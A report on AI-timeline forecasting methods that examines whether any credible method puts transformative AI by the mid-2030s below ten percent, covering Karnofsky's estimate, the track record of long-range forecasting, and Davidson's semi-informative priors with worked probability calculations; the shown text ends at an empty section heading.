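# Does any credible forecasting method put transformative AI by the mid-2030s below ten percent?

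## The 2021 claim of more than ten percent by 2036

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world, and they call these estimates "AI timelines". Some ask researchers for their estimates, some extrapolate the growth of computing power, and others work from economic history or market prices. Their answers can differ by decades. The nearer dates matter most for policy, because even a one-in-ten chance of upheaval within 10 or 15 years could change what a government or charity does today.

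In September 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that makes grants for work on AI risk. His influential estimate summarised several years of technical reports, most of them from his own organisation.

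The 10% figure is older than those reports. Karnofsky had far more research to support it by 2021, but he had already held it for five years. In May 2016, his *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, a view he called moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He relied a little on surveys and trend lines, but mainly on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the remaining obstacles. All three were his friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

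### What would count as transformative AI

Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI (TAI) in 2021 was AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His 2016 definition was more exact: AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also described systems that would probably qualify. One is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Another is AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. He also allowed for AI-based surveillance or weapons powerful enough to drive the transition themselves.

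Readers tended to picture something smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct this with charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, on which the Industrial Revolution has a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. His *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) adds that the change need not be complete by the stated year, as long as AI has more or less locked it in. Similarly, the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been inevitable by 1810, although most of them came later. Ordinary economic growth in 2036 would therefore not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

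Karnofsky's 2021 estimate was for a system he named PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement," in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA is one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He reasoned that a shortage of minds limits innovation, and that machines would end the shortage if they could do research, including research into better machines, and could be copied at will.

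He chose this partly to avoid the more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. A system could automate science while lacking many human abilities. Since AGI could also do the work of PASTA, PASTA should be at least as probable as AGI by any given date.

### The summary table

Karnofsky presented his evidence in a table of six rows. Only three rows contain a probability for 2036, each for a slightly different event.

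| Line of evidence | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% | TAI, defined by its effect on economic growth |
| Is this the "most important century"? | no figure | no figure | no figure | – |
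| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% | AGI |
| Economic growth studies | no figure | explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, in one projection | no figure | World economy grows by more than 30% a year |
| Record of past AI forecasts | no figure | no figure | no figure | – |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds | TAI |

The 20% comes from a survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. The median answer was about 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but about 2138 among respondents who were instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky took this gap as a sign that the researchers had not thought hard about the questions. He called the survey consistent with his own probabilities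 but "potentially not very informative".

For the biological anchors row, his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI model as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do. Her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036, so "more than 10%" understates her result.

Karnofsky grouped the other four rows under "burden of proof", which concerns how surprising TAI would be to someone who had not yet looked at AI in any detail. The "most important century" row covers the objection that there are a great many centuries, past and future, so the odds that ours is the pivotal one start at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky replied that this century is visibly unusual on other grounds, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The growth studies give a date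 range for an economic explosion and conclude that economics provides no good reason to rule out TAI this century. The row on past forecasts covers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. The historical review he cited found one real peak of hype about human-level machines, from 1956 to 1973, and little talk of them as a medium-term prospect for some time afterwards.

The remaining method is the semi-informative prior, a probability based only on how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI without success. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Karnofsky's own table in 2021 therefore included a serious method that came out under 10%. Karnofsky acknowledged that Davidson's figures were lower than his, "but not much lower", and concluded that the detailed evidence about AI needed to raise the probability only slightly to reach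 his estimate. He also pointed out that Davidson's figures are for AGI, and that TAI could come sooner if it does not require AGI.

### From six rows to one estimate

Karnofsky acknowledged that no formula connects the rows to the final figure. Election forecasters can look back at hundreds of polls and how accurate polls have been, but a forecaster of TAI has no comparable record and must judge which data matter. He found the biological anchors the most informative of his sources. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later instalment of the same series, he thought Cotra's dates were more likely too late than too early, because someone might find a cheaper method than the brute-force training whose cost she had estimated. But he preferred to err on the conservative side with such claims, so his guesses ended up similar to hers.

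Karnofsky also wrote that he was especially sceptical of TAI by 2036 or earlier because economic growth in rich countries had been steady or slowing, with no sign of an AI boom in the data he had. He did not say how much this lowered his estimate.

A weighted average of just Davidson's 8% and Cotra's 18% falls below 10% only if Davidson's estimate gets more than four fifths of the weight. That weighting is coherent for someone who thinks brain comparisons are nearly worthless as evidence, a view Karnofsky plainly did not hold.

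The rows also depend on one another. Karnofsky's reading of the survey matches the one in Cotra's report, which he cites. Cotra took her estimates of brain size from another Open Philanthropy report, by Joe Carlsmith, and one of the two growth studies reuses much of the analysis in the other. A single mistaken assumption could easily affect several rows, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if the rows were independent.

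### The red-team review

In June 2022, two outside reviewers, Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm, published *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* as part of a competition to find faults in influential work. They concluded that the estimate was reasonable given the reports behind it. They fitted a probability curve to each of the three numerical rows, using its figures for 2036 and 2100, and combined the curves in four ways. They read the survey as implying 25% by 2036 rather than 20%.

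Three of the combinations gave 18% or 19% by 2036, and the fourth gave 8%. The difference is purely statistical. The method behind the 8% gives more weight to the narrower curves and then makes the combined curve narrower than any of them, which is the usual way to pool independent measurements of a single quantity. A narrower curve has thinner tails, which lowers the estimate for 2036 because that year falls in the early tail. Since the rows are not independent, the narrowing is hard to justify, and the 18% and 19% better summarize what the three reports jointly implied. Grilo and Holm offered the exercise only as a rough check.

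Grilo and Holm were less happy with how Karnofsky had presented the estimate. They wanted a definition of TAI that someone could test against events, either a list of criteria or a single condition, and they asked how much weight each source had received. Karnofsky had said in a footnote that the sources forecast something at least as capable as PASTA, so their figures should if anything be too low, and that this was not a major issue. Grilo and Holm asked why it wasn't. They also counted six of the nine linked studies as Open Philanthropy's own, suggested adding prediction platforms and other surveys, and wondered whether relevant work in China had been missed because of the language barrier.

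Karnofsky's recorded response after seeing an earlier draft was small. He added a note that the study of past AI forecasts had not been externally reviewed. The post still gives no weights, which is a more serious gap because without them nobody can work out how his estimate should move when one of the rows changes.

### The missing experts

Karnofsky wrote that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his probabilities, because no field of experts on the subject existed. The question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, philosophy and history, and no credential covers all of it. He thought it a mistake to rely on AI researchers alone, and compared this to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Open Philanthropy had instead paid for outside reviews of its main reports. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, though in his view they never showed that a report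 contradicted settled opinion.

He took seriously the objection that the discussion is too small and insular, and that it would be better to wait for a mature field. He answered that there may not be time to wait, that publishing a claim is the best way to attract people who can refute it, and that ignoring every idea without a consensus behind it would shut out true ideas along with false ones. These are decent reasons to act on an uncertain estimate, but they don't help determine whether the right number is 15% or 5%.

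Something closer to a field has since appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports new forecasts from a standing panel that includes superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

### Why a 2021 figure does not carry over to 2026

The percentages in the table are cumulative probabilities, the chance that the event has happened by the end of a given year, so within one forecast they never fall as the year gets later. A forecast's 10th percentile is the year in which that probability reaches 10%. Karnofsky's 10th percentile falls before the end of 2036, and his 50th percentile, or median, is about 2060.

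A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. The one that matters now is the chance of TAI by 2036 given that it has not arrived by the end of 2026. If F(year) stands for the cumulative probability, the rule is:

(F(2036) − F(2026)) ÷ (1 − F(2026))

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave transformative AI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and 4 of those 12 percentage points fell before the end of 2026. Those early years have now passed without it. Of the original 100 points, 96 remain, and 8 of them fall in the coming decade. The passage of time alone has therefore lowered the forecaster's probability to 8 ÷ 96, or about 8.3%, which is below ten percent.

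In 2021, 2036 was 15 years away, and in December 2026 it is ten. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, 10% over 15 years would mean 0.7% a year, which gives only 6.8% over ten years. Reaching 10% in the remaining decade takes about 1.05% a year, twice the rate that Karnofsky's original 20-year window required in 2016. A 10% chance by 2036 is therefore a stronger claim the later it is made. Because he wrote "at least" and "more than", readers cannot tell whether he raised his estimate between 2016 and 2021 or was well above 10% all along.

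The yearly chance can also vary. Forecasts based on the falling price of computing put most of their probability before the end of 2036 in the later years, so that probability drops little as the early years pass without transformative AI. If only 1 of the 12 percentage points in the example had fallen before the end of 2026, the updated figure would still be 11%.

All of this assumes that the forecaster has learned nothing since 2021 except that TAI has not arrived, but AI has also improved a good deal. When Karnofsky was writing, GPT-3 was among the largest AI models, and he compared its output to that of a person who spends no more than a second of thought on each word. By April 2026, on the benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute used, the best AI model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. The years that have passed without TAI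 lower the 2021 figure, while this kind of progress raises it, and finding the net effect requires running each method again with current inputs.

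## What makes a forecasting method credible

Whether any credible method puts transformative AI by the mid-2030s below ten percent depends partly on what "credible" means, since almost anyone can produce a low or high estimate. Six tests are worth applying to every method, all of which concern how it reaches its estimate rather than the size of the estimate.

### Six tests

A forecast should name an event that people could recognise if it happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call this the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what its words mean. "Transformative AI" does poorly on this test, as Grilo and Holm complained. In a 2016 review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser suggested a stricter target, a machine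 that matches the median worker in 95% of American occupations after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A lower cost limit would define a different event, probably with a later date. Some methods forecast something easier to recognise, such as explosive growth, but then someone has to argue separately for its link to transformative AI.

A method also needs to give a probability distribution, because a single date does not determine the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose two forecasters both have bell curves centred on 2050. The forecaster with a standard deviation of 8 years gives a 4% probability by 2036, which is below ten percent, while the one with a standard deviation of 20 years gives 24%.

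Other people should be able to inspect a method's inputs and change them, and changing an important input should change the forecast. In 2016 Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the number they disagreed about. When he did change someone's mind about one part of an argument, their overall estimate rarely changed, which suggests that the estimate hadn't come from the argument.

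The fourth test is a track record or, failing that, a back-test, which runs the method on data available at an earlier date and compares the result with what happened. Without either, it can be hard to tell a careful model from an elaborate guess. No method can have a record of forecasting TAI itself, so the evidence has to come from forecasts of other events or from tests of parts of the method.

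A credible forecast should not rest on inputs that later events have refuted. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament made predictions about growth in training compute that had proved false by the time of the review. Their final probability could still be right, but nobody knows what it would have been with the correct input. Readers can replace a false input in a published model and run it again, whereas updating a survey requires asking the respondents again.

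The last test is whthe forecast allows for the model being wrong, which matters most when the figure is very low. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and a forecaster is 70% confident in the model and would put the chance at 30% if it is wrong. The combined probability is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30%, or 10.4%. To stay at 2%, the forecaster needs either great confidence in the model or some other reason to think the chance is low.

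### The record of long-range forecasts

The track-record test is the hardest to meet, because very little evidence exists on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy and concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had been overconfident. Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, without which an excellent record might only reflect easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the best-known exercises never went back to check the results.

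Some reviewers have scored old technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at 11 years or more. It also cites validation studies by Halal, in which ten-year forecasts missed by only a few years on average. The steep drop in the first study is worrying for a claim made in 2021 about 2036, 15 years ahead. But a success rate doesn't measure how good a forecaster's probabilities are. Someone who gives a 14% chance to events that happen 14% of the time is well calibrated. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random-guessing baseline that Fye and colleagues used.

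Tetlock and colleagues have much better data, but only a small amount. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

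| Source of forecast | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate for every country | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "No change" for every country | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base rates in the table were calculated with hindsight, so beating them takes skill. In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Border specialists did no better than anyone else, and errors on border questions grew two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear questions. Long-range forecasting skill therefore exists in at least one field, but expertise in a subject does not guarantee it.

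Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they picked slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance. Their answer scale was also too coarse to test a ten percent line. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of the answers were zero. Both 7% and 12% become 10% on that scale, so the study does not show whether anyone can distinguish them 10 or 25 years ahead.

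Nuclear war is a closer parallel to TAI, since the forecasters had almost no history to work from. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no nuclear weapons were used, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

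Waiting until the end of 2036 will do little to settle which side of ten percent was right in 2026, unless transformative AI arrives by then. If it has not arrived, the outcome will favour a forecaster who said 5% over one who said 15% by only 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.1 to 1. If it has, the outcome will favour the second forecaster by 3 to 1.

A possible substitute is to score short-range forecasts and trust the people or methods that do well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether near-term results can validate longer forecasts. It contrasts a suggested limit of about five years for geopolitical forecasts with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which was a good guide for nearly 50 years. The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to answer this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy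 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That result gives little reason so far to prefer either group's long-range views. Some short-range errors about AI have at least been consistent, with forecasters underestimating progress on benchmarks in a 2021 contest and again in its 2023 sequel, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts.

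### AI predictions before 2015

The best-known study of past AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), is much more critical of experts. It used a database of 257 predictions dating back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, usually the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that then-current predictions looked like the failed ones.

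Armstrong and Sotala first concluded that experts and non-experts made similar predictions because of a spreadsheet error. *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains that the column they read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, 54% of AGI researchers had put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism. The samples are small, but the groups' predictions do look different.

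The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies as selection bias. By 2012, a 1990 prediction of AI by 2010 had failed, but a 1990 prediction of AI by 2040 could not have failed yet. Failed predictions therefore disproportionately have short timelines. If they still resemble the full set of predictions, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

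AI Impacts then removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries from the database and compared the dates in the remaining 65 predictions. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions of years until AI. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, but a 1973 survey of 63 computer scientists was not. Its median was 50 years, although its form seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Public predictions also tended to be about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them, so a list of famous people's predictions is a poor sample of informed opinion.

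Even after these corrections, forecasters still tend to put AI about two decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even after moving 13 years earlier in a single year, the median forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, still within the usual range. This pattern is weaker evidence of guesswork than it seems, because someone who gives AI a constant 3% chance of arriving each year will always have a median about 23 years away, however many years pass without it.

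Armstrong and Sotala's more theoretical advice has held up better than their statistics. They observed that experts do well on problems with repetition and quick feedback, and AI timelines offer neither. They also distinguished "grind", where money and labour bring fairly predictable progress, from "insight", where they don't. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would solve it. Anyone who extrapolates a trend to TAI is assuming that the remaining work is mostly grind, and should argue for that assumption openly.

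### Choosing the tests to suit the answer

When evidence is this thin, people can easily adjust their standard of credibility to exclude forecasts they dislike. Tetlock and colleagues describe how people ask "must I believe this?" of inconvenient findings and "can I believe this?" of convenient ones. A sceptic might demand a ten-year track record from every method that gives 20%, then accept 3% from a method with no record. Someone worried about AI might dismiss base rates as too crude but accept comparisons with the brain that nobody can back-test.

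Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps design a study together and commit beforehand to how far each possible result would change their minds. The equivalent for AI timelines is to set the tests for a method before looking at its results, and to count the same defect equally against high and low probabilities. The claim that transformative AI won't happen by 2036 is also a forecast, with a probability of zero, so it has to pass the same tests even if every method that forecasts transformative AI is rejected.

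### Counting the same evidence twice

Other forecasts have depended on one another, as Karnofsky's sources did. Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that simple extrapolations of computer hardware matched the opinions of AI experts fairly closely. But the extrapolations had been famous for years, and he suspected that they had influenced the experts. About 70% of the individual predictions he examined came from just three sources: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a set of interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. More recent forecasts also overlap. Eli Lifland was involved in two that 80,000 Hours reviews, one from the forecasting group Samotsvety and one from the AI 2027 scenario.

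A standard formula gives a sense of the cost. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is worth as much as this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Averaging forecasts removes the errors that differ between forecasters but leaves the ones they share. Nobody has measured how correlated the errors of different methods are for AI timelines. If the correlation were 0.5, six methods would be as informative as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more methods of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.

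Low estimates can share errors too. If three sceptical forecasts all depend on companies adopting AI slowly, they amount to roughly one argument, and evidence of fast adoption would weaken all three.

### Three readings of "credible"

Under a strict reading of "credible", a method must pass all six tests in full, including a scored record of forecasting comparable events about ten years ahead. No kind of method does, so the answer to this report's question would be "no", but only because no method is credible. This reading also rules out every method that gives a probability above ten percent.

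On a loose reading, a forecast is "credible" if it comes from an informed person or model and gives a probability with some reasons. So many forecasts meet that standard that at least one is almost bound to be below ten percent, and readers would learn little from a "yes".

The moderate reading is more useful. Under this reading, a credible method must forecast a recognisable event, or explicitly link one to TAI, and give a probability by the mid-2030s. Its inputs must be open and up to date, and it must make some allowance for error in the model. A back-test of part of the method or a good short-range record can substitute for a full track record.

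| Kind of method | Main obstacle on the strict reading | What it needs on the moderate reading |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | No scored record on comparable inventions | An update for the years and effort since publication |
| Compute estimates | No back-test of the step from computation to ability | A new run with current costs and algorithms |
| Performance trends | A benchmark is not TAI | A stated probability for the step from benchmark to TAI |
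| Growth models | Very few past accelerations to test against | A distribution instead of a single date |
| Market prices | No probability without added assumptions | Those assumptions, stated so that others can vary them |
| Surveys of researchers | Reasons mostly hidden | Recent answers, with the effect of question wording reported |
| Tournaments and panels | Scores cover only short horizons | Recent forecasts with published reasons |
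| Argued sceptical cases | Often no probability and no record | A probability, with steps that others can vary |

Of the methods that count as credible on the moderate reading, surveys are the most doubtful, because nobody can inspect how respondents reached their answers. They still qualify because researchers can at least vary the questions and the sample and see how much the answers change.

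## Base rates from the history of AI research

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. AGI has no base rate because nobody has built it, so a forecaster has to take one from other ambitious technologies and then adjust for the decades AI researchers have already spent without success. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) attempts this in detail and is the source of the 8% in Karnofsky's table.

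Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably assign, at the start of 2021, to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

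### Laplace's rule

The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about the sun. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then:

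(successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

It is as if you had watched two extra trials before starting, one a success and the other a failure.

Applied to AGI, Laplace's rule of succession treats each calendar year as a trial and the years 1957 to 2020 as 64 failures. It gives 2021 a 1 in 66 chance of success, 2022 a 1 in 67 chance if 2021 fails, and so on. The combined chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 20%.

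Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast. The rule's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

### The four inputs and the formula

Davidson kept the trials but made four of Laplace's assumptions adjustable. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort would have succeeded. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. The others are the start date, the definition of a trial, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

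Suppose a forecaster starts with an annual chance of 1 in 100 and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1 in 150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1 in 600, and with ten it falls only to 1 in 105. Davidson found the last two changes unreasonable for a problem whose difficulty is so uncertain. He preferred using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and used 1 for most of the report.

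With one virtual success the mathematics is short. Write the first-trial probability as 1/f. After n failures, the next trial has a 1/(f + n) chance of success, so it fails with probability (f + n − 1)/(f + n). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply m such fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving:

chance of success within m trials = 1 − (f + n − 1) ÷ (f + n + m − 1)

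This simplifies to m ÷ (f + n + m − 1). Before any failures, a first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means an even chance of AGI within 299 years.

At the start of 2021, n was 64 and m was 16. At the end of 2026, with no AGI, n is 70 and m is 10.

| First-trial probability | AGI in 2021–2036, after failure through 2020 | AGI in 2027–2036, after failure through 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% |
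| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The probability in every row falls by three eighths. Past and future trials always total 80, so the denominator is fixed and the probability is proportional to the number of years remaining. In 2021, a first-trial probability above 1/81 was enough to put AGI by 2036 over ten percent. It now takes one above 1/21, and Davidson thought anything above 1/50 was hard to justify. If trials are calendar years beginning in 1956, the method now puts AGI by 2036 comfortably below ten percent.

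The start date has only a modest effect on the 2036 figure if early years are weighted by how much technology advanced. People have tried to automate their work since antiquity, and counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would cut the figure from 4.2% to about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, using French economic output per person as a guide, the whole period before 1956 came to only 139 trials, which lowers the figure to 3.1%. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%. The late start matters more for forecasters who thought AGI was fairly easy, because it removes 44 years of failures that would have counted heavily against that view. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it raises the 2021 figure from 8.9% to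 12%.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Because so much depends on the first-trial probability, Davidson estimated it using four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI arguably resembles. He called the arguments from all four "fairly weak".

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Weight Davidson gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
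| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter reading | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the scientific fields, Davidson listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter version for general readers, gives some examples. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and the first nuclear power plant was running by 1951. Most of today's classes of antibiotics reached the market between 1900 and 1962. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, Davidson's cautious reading assumes only a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

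In the argument from transformative technologies, Davidson counted only two in about 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumed that such events become more likely when technology in general is advancing faster, which puts the annual chance of a third in modern times between 1/130 and 1/40. If the chance were the same every year throughout history, a third would be extremely unlikely in any given year. AGI is only one of the technologies that might cause the next transformation, so its annual chance should be lower than the chance of a transformation from any source.

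The class of current projects limits how high the probability can be. If researchers are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each gets a generous probability, the method will predict far more successes than anyone expects. Davidson thought it sensible to expect fewer than one such technology every twenty years, which caps the first-trial probability at about 1/100. The figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts data on how long conjectures stay open. Of the four classes, mathematics has the best data but, in Davidson's view, resembles AGI the least.

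He chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single value, but he didn't use a formula to derive these numbers from the classes. He also admitted that he sometimes judged inputs by whether the resulting probability of AGI looked reasonable. This is a sensible way to catch absurd inputs, but it means the output partly reflects his prior opinion, so critics can't treat it as an independent measurement.

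### Trials counted in researchers and computing power

Counting trials in calendar years is crude because it treats a year with a handful of researchers the same as a year with many thousands. Davidson's second kind of trial is instead a 1% increase in the total years AI researchers have worked so far. This builds in diminishing returns, since each further 1% takes more work than the one before.

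Davidson set the first-trial probability for these smaller trials by assuming that the calendar-year figures suit a field growing at a typical rate. American research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research grew by about 11% a year according to his preferred source, a count of peer-reviewed papers, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half typical years of progress. The 64 years to 2020 become about 160 failures, and the next 16 years become 40 new trials. With f at 300, the formula gives 40/499, or 8%, almost twice the calendar-year result.

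If growth has stayed at 11%, six more years of failure lower this to 25/499, or 5%. After 175 failed trials, raising the probability to ten percent would take about 53 trials in the coming decade, which requires total research effort to grow by about 25% a year. Davidson counted only human researchers, so anyone who thinks AI systems now do a meaningful share of the research has a reason to use a higher growth rate than the headcount gives.

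The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. To compare computation with researchers, Davidson used OpenAI's analysis of progress in image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Davidson explained in the shorter version that, by this measure, a 20% increase in computation is equivalent to about one ordinary year.

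Computation has grown far faster than that. Davidson assumed that its price would fall another 100-fold by 2036 and that the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion by then. With f at 300, the $100 million case gives a probability of 7% and the $100 billion case gives 13%.

He averaged these results with three other versions that use biology to set the scale. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a single training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Another assumes the same chance by the time a run uses as much as the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed over the course of evolution. The third drops the repeated trials and assigns 4% to each of the 20 tenfold increases in computation between running a brain for two weeks and re-running evolution, for a total of 80%. The average of all four versions is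 15%.

Failure has the opposite effect in that last version, because each tenfold increase that doesn't produce AGI raises the probability of each remaining one. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run of 2026 used 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that the figure will grow another 10,000-fold by the end of 2036. About 5.7 of the 20 increases have failed, which leaves 77 of the original 100 percentage points. The next four increases hold 16 of those 77 points, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 21%. In 2021 the same version gave 15% with low spending and 29% with high spending. Under the same supposition, the version based on f = 300 gives just under 8%, slightly above its 2021 figure for low spending despite six more years without AGI. A forecast tied to computation therefore depends less on how many years have passed than on whether computation has grown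 faster than the forecaster assumed.

| Kind of trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

### Combining the versions

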